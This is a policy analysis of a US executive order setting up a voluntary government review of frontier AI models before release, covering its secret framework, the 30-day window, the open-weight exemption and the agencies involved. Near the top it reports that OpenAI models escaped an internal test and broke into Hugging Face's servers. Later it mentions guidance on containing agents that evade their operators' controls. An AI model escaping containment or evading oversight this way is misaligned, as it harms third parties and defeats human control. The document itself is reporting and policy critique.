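On September 10, CBS News reported that Anthropic had shut down several efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic found these cases itself. They show that the risk extends beyond hacking, but it is unclear whether a government review would have prevented them.

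A test of hacking ability also cannot show whether a model will attack somebody without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A benchmark might have shown that the models could do this, but testers would have had to watch how they behaved when stuck on a task to learn that they were likely to do it. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that outside evaluators who work on this kind of failure cannot find out whether the government tests for it.

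### What officials have confirmed about the framework

The order set out what the framework should contain but left agencies to write the rules. Officials have confirmed little about the finished framework. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, August 3, 2026) that it "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration was discussing the next steps with industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. An official also confirmed to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents. Neither outlet named the official.

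Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, spoke on the record at a conference in Las Vegas that week. He said the framework needed a "flexible" structure that encouraged industry and government to share information, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. He argued that formal regulation would hold back the industry and be out of date within 48 hours of being adopted. His remarks explain why he favours a voluntary scheme but give little detail about how this one works.

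The most specific official information came from the lawsuit. Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies, and sued on September 1. The government replied on October 30 with a list of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, which is consistent with the official's statement that agencies met the August 1 deadline. Seven pages is short for a framework that must cover access, security, intellectual property and the choice of partners, although agencies may have put the details elsewhere.

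### What unnamed sources told reporters

Most other information about the framework comes from people who attended the August 4 White House meetings or were briefed on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies represented, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the Fortune article that first reported Microsoft's attendance.

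Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three sources, first reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Later that day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Its sources said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported the same from a person familiar with the briefing.

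If this account is right, the framework differs significantly from the order. The order covers a model if its hacking ability passes a threshold, whereas "state-of-the-art" depends on what other models can do. A model could pass the NSA's threshold and still not qualify because a competitor had released something better. As the best models improve, the framework might exempt models as dangerous as those the government reviewed a year earlier. "National security risk" could also cover more than hacking, perhaps including biological weapons. Without the text, we can't tell how these conditions fit together with the classified threshold.

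Axios' sources also said that the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who used it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". It is not clear whose employees this means. Nolan took it to mean that the developer's own staff would have restricted access while the government examined the model. That would be a significant change, because developers often use new models internally before release, and the Hugging Face break-in happened at that stage. But the order requires insider-risk protections when the government has access, so the limit may apply to government employees instead.

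The sources told Axios that officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. They also said officials had encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. A nearly finished model gives testers a better picture of what users will receive. But submitting a model that late leaves the developer less time to fix serious problems, and makes less use of the order's offer to discuss models still under development.

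Two sources told The Daily Signal that some people in the industry left the meeting feeling they had received little guidance on how the framework would work (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Others defended the lack of detail, saying the framework would change as the technology did.

### The reported exemption for open-weight models

Axios appears to have been the first to report, on August 4, that the framework excludes open models. According to its sources, the framework explicitly says that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. Politico and Bloomberg then reported the exemption from their own sources, in stories that other outlets carried on August 5. Bloomberg emphasised that the government would not test open-weight models from China.

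Politico's story also led to some confusion about price. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, wrote that the policy would exempt "a rising breed of lower-cost AI software", but specified that this meant open-source and open-weight models. They did not report a price threshold for exemption. A cheap closed model might still fall outside the framework because it is less capable. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out.

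The order does not require an exemption for open-weight models. Section 3 does not distinguish between models that stay on a developer's servers and models that anyone can download. The exemption may also be temporary. Mitchell was first to report that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models later.

There are practical reasons to leave these models out. Chinese developers are unlikely to give an American intelligence agency early access voluntarily, and once they publish the weights, the government can no longer delay the release. Dahlkamp and colleagues also noted that open models did not yet match the best American systems, so many might not reach the threshold. That argument was already weakening. Bloomberg described recent Chinese open models as rivals to top American ones, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which made investors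 doubt how long the American lead would last.

The reasons for the exemption are less convincing for open-weight models made in the United States. Their developers could volunteer for a review as other developers can, and have more to gain from one because they cannot withdraw a model after publishing it. If the exemption applies to an American model that passes the cyber threshold, the government gives up its only chance to examine the model while the developer can still change the release.

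Nolan reported that the exemption could help open-weight developers catch up with the leading companies because they would face fewer obstacles. But some in the industry feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

### The dispute over secrecy

Few critics object to keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the tasks, they could train their models on them, and scores would be a poor measure of how the models handle new problems. Hostile governments might also learn from the tasks which attacks American agencies can carry out or fear most. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts that officials should not release information that could help someone carry out an AI-powered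 attack. He thinks they can protect it with targeted restrictions and still publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for evaluation.

A secret threshold is harder to justify. Developers would gain little by keeping a model just below a known threshold, because the review is voluntary and they can decline it. A better reason for secrecy is that a precise threshold could reveal what the classified tests measure, but publishing only a general description of the abilities that trigger a review would avoid this.

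The framework's secrecy has drawn the most criticism, because the framework sets out a procedure. In a September 9 letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, led the letter. Semafor first reported it in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

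The letter accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework. It argues that Congress needs the framework to write laws on the same subject, and that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public also has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

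The scheme depends on companies choosing to join, so secrecy may make it less effective. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. This is a more immediate problem for the government than a loss of public trust. Officials could reduce it by briefing more companies privately, but that would not help Congress or outside researchers.

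The administration has not explained its reasons in much detail. Mitchell reported that defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Neither reason fully answers the critics' objections, because agencies often publish rules and later revise them, and the government could remove sensitive passages.

The government has also been unclear about whether the framework is classified. In August the White House official suggested to Axios that it was unclassified, but said this was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone. Yet Bot Mutiny reports that the government later withheld the document under exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 1 protects classified information, exemption 3 covers material that another law keeps secret, and exemption 5 covers privileged government communications, such as internal advice before a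 decision. Only part of the framework may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. But the government also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". His argument applies most directly to exemption 5, which protects internal advice but normally not final decisions. It does not overcome a valid claim that the text is classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

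A Semafor columnist offered a less suspicious explanation, that the government has little to hide because it does not yet have a developed method for judging whether a model is safe. He compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of research and regulation. In his view, the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new abilities that matter for cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The document's length and the companies' complaints about missing guidance are consistent with this view. But if the framework contains so little, publishing it would reveal little to an adversary and would show Congress how much work remains.

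### The NSA as author and judge of the standard

Secrecy makes it harder to check the NSA's work. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, the agency will still use it to decide, and no outside expert will be able to catch the error. The federation wants independent research centres to assess the standards.

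The Food and Drug Administration also writes standards and applies them to individual products, but drug companies can read those standards, receive reasons for a decision and challenge it. Order 14409 provides for none of this. The NSA director must consult other officials, who might notice a mistake, but they all work for the same administration and the order does not require the director to follow their advice.

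If the NSA mistakenly designates a model that is not dangerous, the developer can still refuse to take part, at least formally, or accept a delay of up to 30 days. But if the threshold is too high, a dangerous model can reach trusted partners and then the public without the review the order was meant to provide. Outsiders would struggle to notice this second mistake, because the government does not have to publish the threshold, the scores or a list of the models it has examined.

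## How does the thirty-day window work?

Under section 3(b) of the order, government access lasts for "up to 30 days before they plan to release such models" to "other trusted partners". "They" refers to the developers, so each developer chooses when the period ends. Thirty days is a maximum and there is no minimum, so a developer that offered access for only a week would still meet the clause's terms.

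The order also does not require a company to delay releasing a model until federal testers have finished with it, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### Thirty days before what?

Like the Associated Press, many outlets and analysts gave public release as the end point. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Order After Debate Over Its Reach* (2026) described access up to 30 days before models' "release to the public". Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* gave a similar description, as did the introduction to a collection of expert reactions from the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*). A bulletin from the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order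 Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, gives public release in its opening paragraph but release to trusted partners further down. CNN (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*) and the Council on Foreign Relations (Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*) correctly gave release to trusted partners as the end point.

The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows a partner phase, which adds to the wait, and the order sets no limit on how long that phase can last.

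It also doesn't show who has to wait during the first month. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, warns that the clause could exclude outside evaluators such as UK AISI and the American non-profit METR, as well as security teams at Google and Microsoft. Some of these groups might have found problems that federal testers would miss. Some may not be able to join later either, since Mitchell reported that companies did not know whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners.

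The wording also assumes a partner phase. If a developer releases a model straight to the public, there is no partner date to count back from. Agencies would presumably use the public release date, but the order does not cover this case.

### A worked calendar

Suppose a developer has a finished model, Juniper, in February 2027 and asks the government whether it is covered. The NSA director takes two weeks to decide that it is. The developer and the government then spend two weeks arranging secure access. The government uses its full 30 days, and the partner phase lasts either two weeks or two months.

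| Step | Two-week partner phase | Two-month partner phase |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asks whether Juniper is covered | February 8 | February 8 |
| NSA director designates it | February 22 | February 22 |
| Government access begins | March 8 | March 8 |
| Partners receive it | April 7 | April 7 |
| Public release | April 21 | June 7 |
| **Total from the start of government access** | **44 days** | **91 days** |
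| **Total from the developer's first request** | **72 days** | **119 days** |

The phase in which only selected partners can use a model could realistically last a couple of weeks or more than eight. When OpenAI began a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, its head, Sam Altman, told staff that he hoped for general release a "couple of weeks later", Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been with selected partners for eight weeks when Trump signed the order. Gold reported that Anthropic was then planning to offer a Mythos model to all its customers "in the coming weeks".

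The totals measure elapsed time, and the review may account for only part of it. If the developer would have given Juniper to partners for two weeks anyway, the review adds 30 days, not 44. It adds less if the developer uses those 30 days for tests it had to run anyway. Tech Times notes that federal testing could run alongside a company's own evaluations and outside red-teaming.

If the framework's reported limit on employees' access applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan suggested, they could not easily test and improve the model during the review. The month would then mostly add delay.

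The four weeks before government access are also uncertain. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, points out in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The order lets a developer reduce this uncertainty by asking for a decision while the model is still in training. But an early answer may not hold if later training makes the model much better at hacking.

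### What the clause leaves open

The order does not specify when the 30 days start. They could start on the day of the developer's request, the day of designation, or the day testers can first use the model. If the 30 days for Juniper ran from its designation on February 22, they would end on March 24. Partners would get the model two weeks earlier than in the table, but federal testers would have only 16 days with it.

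Counting the thirty days from the first day of access seems the most sensible choice, but that date could still be disputed. If the developer supplies the ordinary version on March 8 and the version with weakened safeguards on March 18, the developer and the government could reasonably disagree about when access began.

The order also has no rule for pausing or extending the period. Suppose testers find a serious weakness in Juniper on day 25, and the developer spends two weeks retraining the model to fix it. The remaining five days might run during the repair or pause until it is finished, or the agencies might want another 30 days because the model has changed. A developer can always agree to give them more time, but the LessWrong commentary warns that some requests would be hard to refuse, and that officials could delay a model well past 30 days or ask for other concessions.

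Agencies do not have to issue a decision when the window ends. The order does not provide for approval or refusal, so it does not stop a developer from releasing the model on day 31, or on day 10. But officials also help choose the trusted partners, and Chilson found no firm deadline for that choice. A developer without an agreed list by day 30 must keep waiting or go ahead without the government's agreement. It is also unclear whether agencies keep their access once the partners have the model, although CAISI's separate agreements with developers allow testing after release.

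### Does an updated model need a new review?

The order refers to models, but developers often sell models in families and replace individual ones quickly. Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google introduced Argon on October 1. Neon, the fourth model, replaced Argon on November 18.

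If each of the four Google models had needed a full 30-day review and agencies had reviewed them one at a time, the reviews would have taken 120 days. Google released the models over 48 days. Agencies could have kept up by reviewing models in parallel, but with a new one every 16 days on average, they would have had about two from Google under review at any given time, plus other developers' models.

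Some of those reviews might have been unnecessary. Officials might decide that reviewing Google's larger model, Carbon, was enough, since Google sells Neon as a cheaper and faster alternative. But a model's place in the range is a poor guide to its particular skills. In Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Neon ranks third on a general index of ability and first on an index of coding agents. The coding rank matters because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came partly from better coding.

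Variants of a model complicate this further. Google also announced a version called Neon for cyber, which it said would go to trusted defenders a few days after the ordinary model became available. The order assumes the opposite sequence, with selected defenders receiving a model before the public. Google says the cyber version set new highs on several tests of finding and exploiting flaws, the Free Press Journal reports. If the ordinary version were below the classified threshold and the cyber version above it, agencies would need to treat them as two models.

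In a June post quoted by NewsBusters, Sacks said officials had agreed that the order should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not small version changes like the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. But the text of the order contains no such test. It sets a threshold, and any new version that passes it seems to be covered, even if it is only slightly better than the last. The LessWrong commentary also disputes Sacks's example, because Opus 4.8 was substantially better at hacking than 4.7, though the improvement was far smaller than the one Mythos brought.

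A step-change rule would greatly reduce the number of reviews, but it could miss gradual progress. Suppose the government reviews a model that writes 40 working exploits in a test, and each later update raises the number by 20%. No single update is a large jump, but after four of them the model writes 83 exploits, more than twice as many as when it was reviewed. Agencies could avoid this problem by comparing each version with the last one they reviewed rather than the one just before it.

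Even that would not catch every change. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that officials should assess the whole system, including its data and the software around it. A model that seems unremarkable in isolated tests may become a powerful hacking tool when somebody connects it to an automated system with access to real networks (Ferren and Nguyen). A developer could make such a change without changing the model's weights, so a rule that covers only new models would not require another review.

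### How other government reviews run their clocks

American agencies already run several reviews with time limits. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before completing it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. The Commerce Department classifies certain encryption products before companies export them. Statutes set the time limits for the merger and foreign investment reviews, while regulations set the limit for the encryption review.

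| Review | Basic period | Ground for extension | If the agency stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | 30 days for most deals; 15 for cash tender offers | An agency asks for more information. The new period usually ends 30 days after both companies have substantially complied | The companies may complete the merger, though the government can still sue later |
| CFIUS | 45 days for a full notice | Unresolved security concerns, among other grounds, lead to an investigation of up to 45 more days. Extraordinary circumstances allow another 15 | The deal is not cleared, and the government can still act against it |
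| Encryption classification | 30 days | The department needs more information or time for an accurate classification. Days on hold do not count | The exporter may ship under a licence exception, within its limits on products, customers and countries |
| Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | None given | The order gives no consequence, and does not prevent release |

If CFIUS refers a case to the President, he has 15 more days to announce a decision. The full process can take 120 days, or longer if the companies withdraw their notice and refile, which restarts the review.

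These reviews also have clearer starting points. The merger clock normally starts when the agencies have complete filings from both companies, and the CFIUS clock starts when the committee accepts a notice as complete, so a company cannot use up the review time by sending only some of the documents. An equivalent rule for AI models might list what the developer must supply, including the version with weakened safeguards and the software testers need to run it, and start the 30 days once everything works.

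CFIUS is the closest match to the AI review because it deals with national security and many of its filings are voluntary. Companies have a good reason to file because once the committee tells them in writing that it has finished its work, the government can reopen the deal only in limited circumstances, such as when the companies gave false information. Without that clearance, a President could order a foreign buyer to sell the business years later. Order 14409 offers developers no similar protection, so a company that gives the government its full 30 days can still face action under other laws immediately afterward.

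The encryption rules are the most useful on updates. An exporter needs a new classification if it changes a product's cryptographic functions or other technical features that affect the product's eligibility, but not for ordinary patches and upgrades. Officials could write a similar rule for AI models, although it would be harder to apply. An engineer usually knows whether an update changes an encryption algorithm, but a developer may not know that a training run has made its model better at hacking until somebody tests it.

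### Should the window be shorter or longer?

Before Trump signed the order, some in the industry had pushed for a 14-day window, according to Engadget. Gold says companies prefer a shorter review because models develop so quickly. A longer window takes up more of a model's useful life. The LessWrong commentary puts a product cycle at less than 90 days, so the period in the May draft could have kept a model from partners until its successor was almost ready.

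A shorter window also means fewer models under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months, and question whether CAISI could handle the queue under a 90-day window. At that pace, agencies would be reviewing about six models at a time with 90-day reviews, two with 30-day reviews, and about one with 14-day reviews. A longer window would leave fewer staff for each model, so tripling the time would not triple the amount of testing.

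Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Sacks called the reduction to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. His claim is plausible only if the government's tests overlap with work the developer would be doing anyway. In the Juniper example, a developer ready to give the model to partners on March 8 would lose a month.

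Other critics doubted that the government had a use for the time. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Insurance Journal that early access to a model can't be acted on directly, as an ordinary report of a software flaw can. A software maker can learn from such a report what to repair, but someone has to use a model before anyone learns anything from it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who joined OpenAI later in June, asked what the intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make models safer. These objections apply to a window of any length, but more strongly to a long one.

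The main argument for more time is that institutions may need longer than thirty days to prepare. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council notes that Washington took roughly two months to coordinate a response to Mythos, and asks whether a 30-day buffer is enough for organisations that already struggle to move quickly (deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues). Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations adds that defenders often find flaws more easily than they fix them. School districts, water plants and volunteer-run software projects have trouble installing fixes consistently, and another few weeks might help them.

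But a longer government window is a poor way to give these organisations more time. They cannot use the model until the partner phase, so extending the government's period from 30 days to 90 would make them wait two months longer. They would benefit only if agencies used those months to find flaws and pass on the fixes, perhaps through the Treasury's clearinghouse. A longer partner phase would be a more direct way to help defenders prepare. The case for lengthening the government's window depends mainly on how long good testing takes.

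The voluntary design also limits how long the window can be. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council can easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process. Each extra week makes skipping the review more attractive, and if a company skips it, the government gets no time to review the model before release.

### A fixed limit with release by default

The AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy is more concerned with what happens when the window ends than with its exact length. After the restricted release of GPT-5.6, she concluded that officials had not defined when the window starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it expires. She proposes a fixed maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government has a legal basis for stopping it. Officials who wanted to continue a restriction would have to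 name the law they were using and give their reasons.

De Mooy would also limit the government to five possible decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Each decision would come with a written explanation tied to published standards. In the Juniper example, agencies that needed more time after April 7 would have to set an end date for the delay, such as April 21, and explain what evidence they still needed.

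De Mooy's release-by-default rule would change little legally, since the order already leaves the decision to the developer, but it would limit informal pressure. A company that depends on government contracts may feel unable to release a model while officials are still asking questions, even though no law prevents it. Under the rule, it could cite the deadline as its reason for going ahead. Before the final text was public, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget about a related worry, that an opaque process would let an administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons.

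A dangerous model could go out because testers were short of staff or the developer was slow to provide what they needed. Starting the clock only when the developer has supplied everything on the list, as the merger rules do, would deal with slow developers. Letting officials delay release to gather more evidence would help when testers are short of staff, provided that officials could not renew the delay indefinitely. Release by default is easier to accept for a model on the developer's own servers than for an open-weight model, which the company cannot withdraw.

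The rule would have to specify whether it means release to partners or to the public. Under the order, the government's window ends when partners receive the model, and the partner phase has no time limit. If the default applied only to the partner release, Juniper could go to a few dozen selected organisations on April 7 and stay with them indefinitely while officials discussed its public release. To give the public the certainty that De Mooy wants, the partner phase would need its own time limit, with the same default when it expired.

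## Which agencies carry out the review, and are they equipped for it?

How much the government can learn in thirty days depends on who does the testing. The order offers "the Federal Government" access but does not name an agency to run the tests, and it divides the preparatory work among several bodies.

### The division of labour

The last column of the table lists pressures that each body's other duties could create. They are not findings of misconduct.

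| Body | Part in the review | Relevant expertise | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Helps create the benchmark and framework; leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | Knowledge of banks and close contact with them | May favour financial firms when officials choose who gets early access |
| NSA | Helps create the benchmark and framework; its director designates covered models | Breaking into and protecting computer systems | Can use unrepaired flaws for spying |
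| CISA | Helps create the benchmark and framework; its director advises on designation | Contact with the agencies and infrastructure operators that must install repairs | Must also get security tools to defenders, so may favour early access |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Advises on the benchmark, framework and designation | Coordinating cyber policy across agencies | Serves a President who wants American AI companies to stay ahead |
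| White House science office | Its head advises on the benchmark, framework and designation | Science and technology policy | The same as ONCD's |
| Commerce Department | Advises on the benchmark and framework through NIST | Testing frontier models | Promotes American business |

The Commerce Department nearly had no formal role in the review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, points out that officials added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultation chain only after the May draft. The signed order still does not require the NSA director to consult Commerce before designating a model. Commerce therefore has no guaranteed say in which models the government reviews, even though it already had testing agreements with the main developers.

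The Treasury's largest task is the clearinghouse. The department had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the order relies on existing funds. The service also found it unclear what resources agencies would have to build the benchmark.

The clearinghouse may now also help choose trusted partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI must get government approval for their partner lists through the GOLD EAGLE programme. The White House calls participation voluntary. If CNBC's sources are right, a department with close ties to banks leads the programme that helps decide whether a bank or a water company gets a model first.

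CISA's work is defensive, so its interests are simpler. Its value to the review depends on whether it has enough staff to turn test results into warnings and repairs. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "gutting of agencies" undermines trust in its capacity to oversee AI risks.

### The NSA's interest in hacking

The NSA's staff break into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence, so they can judge better than most whether a model could do this well. The same work gives the agency a conflict of interest, because it has a use for the flaws that such a model finds.

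Suppose a model finds a flaw during a review in a router used by both American hospitals and a foreign ministry. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the hospitals can fix their routers, but so can the ministry, and the NSA loses a way into the ministry's network. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, the hospitals remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds it. The government has a standing process in which several agencies decide whether to disclose such flaws. The order does not mention that process or require the NSA to give the clearinghouse what it finds during a review.

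The agency probably has less reason than usual to keep the flaw secret, because the model will soon be released and outsiders using it may find the same flaw. The agency could still exploit the flaw in the meantime, and the public record doesn't show whether it has.

The NSA is also a likely customer. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency that decides whether a model is dangerous may want that model for its own staff, and a developer hoping for government business has another reason to cooperate. The research service also warns that details of many companies' models, gathered in federal systems, would be an attractive target for hackers.

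### The White House cyber office

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) has done much more than advise, though its formal role is only advisory. The order has the agencies consult the White House chief of staff "through" the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, which gives the office a political role as well as a technical one.

ONCD is probably the main point of contact for developers. On May 19, before Trump had signed the executive order, it briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on the planned review, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). In September it reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers. At the end of October it sent Protect Democracy the letter refusing to release key framework documents, as The Information reported.

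Having one office deal with the companies makes sense when so many agencies are involved. But ONCD is a policy office and depends on others for technical testing. It also answers directly to the President, so a company may struggle to tell whether a request is based on a test result or a political preference.

### The testing centre and its reports

The Commerce Department's centre, first known as the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice and its leaders more than twice. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported that its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, negotiated the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI.

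He also changed its purpose. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. Oduro (2025) notes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that CAISI was also to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Those two duties give the centre a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

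CAISI nevertheless kept testing and published some of its results, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, credits the centre with finding significant security weaknesses in DeepSeek's open-source models and with showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. Businesses could use that information when deciding which model to install.

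CAISI stopped publishing reports on its model reviews in June 2026, after officials told it to pause them while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources also described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

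Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on June 30 asking it to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers and testing organisations improve their own work, which a classified benchmark cannot do.

The centre was still not publishing its research in November, though agencies had finished the framework in early August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The pause would have been easy to defend if it had ended when the framework was finished. If the framework exempts open-weight models, as reported, the pause also leaves Chinese models like DeepSeek's with neither a review under the order nor a public federal evaluation.

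The centre still publishes general guidance. In October it issued, with the NSA and CISA, ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing, Executive Gov reported. These include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. The document draws on the centre's experience running secure tests of frontier models. It shows that the three bodies can produce technical work together, but advice for developers does not replace reports on how particular models performed.

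### Directors and money

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and lasted four days. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Officials could have addressed the possible conflict of interest from his recent work there by keeping him out of decisions about the company. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that accounts of the removal attributed it partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

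His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In a May statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), he called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI". He resigned in July, after three months in the job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

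Fall left the job less than two weeks before the framework was due. A temporary head can keep tests running but has less standing to defend the centre in a dispute with the NSA or the White House.

The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn, after Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI.

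Assuming a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISI's $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing, secure buildings or outside experts. UK AISI's budget would employ 320 on the same assumption. The US has more capacity than CAISI's budget suggests because the NSA can also test models, though its spending is secret. But the NSA's expertise is mainly in hacking, so it would find it harder to make up for a shortage in biological and chemical weapons work, which is part of CAISI's remit.

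OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in Congress, wants to make it a permanent unit of NIST by law, MeriTalk reported. Such a law would make the centre harder for a later administration to close or move, but would not by itself add staff.

### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. Budd's letter fits that account, since he addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios, not Lutnick.

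On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but leave its form uncertain. Neither describes a legal transfer of the whole centre out of Commerce.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A tester who found a serious danger would have to report it to officials who work for Trump. Without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had softened the findings.

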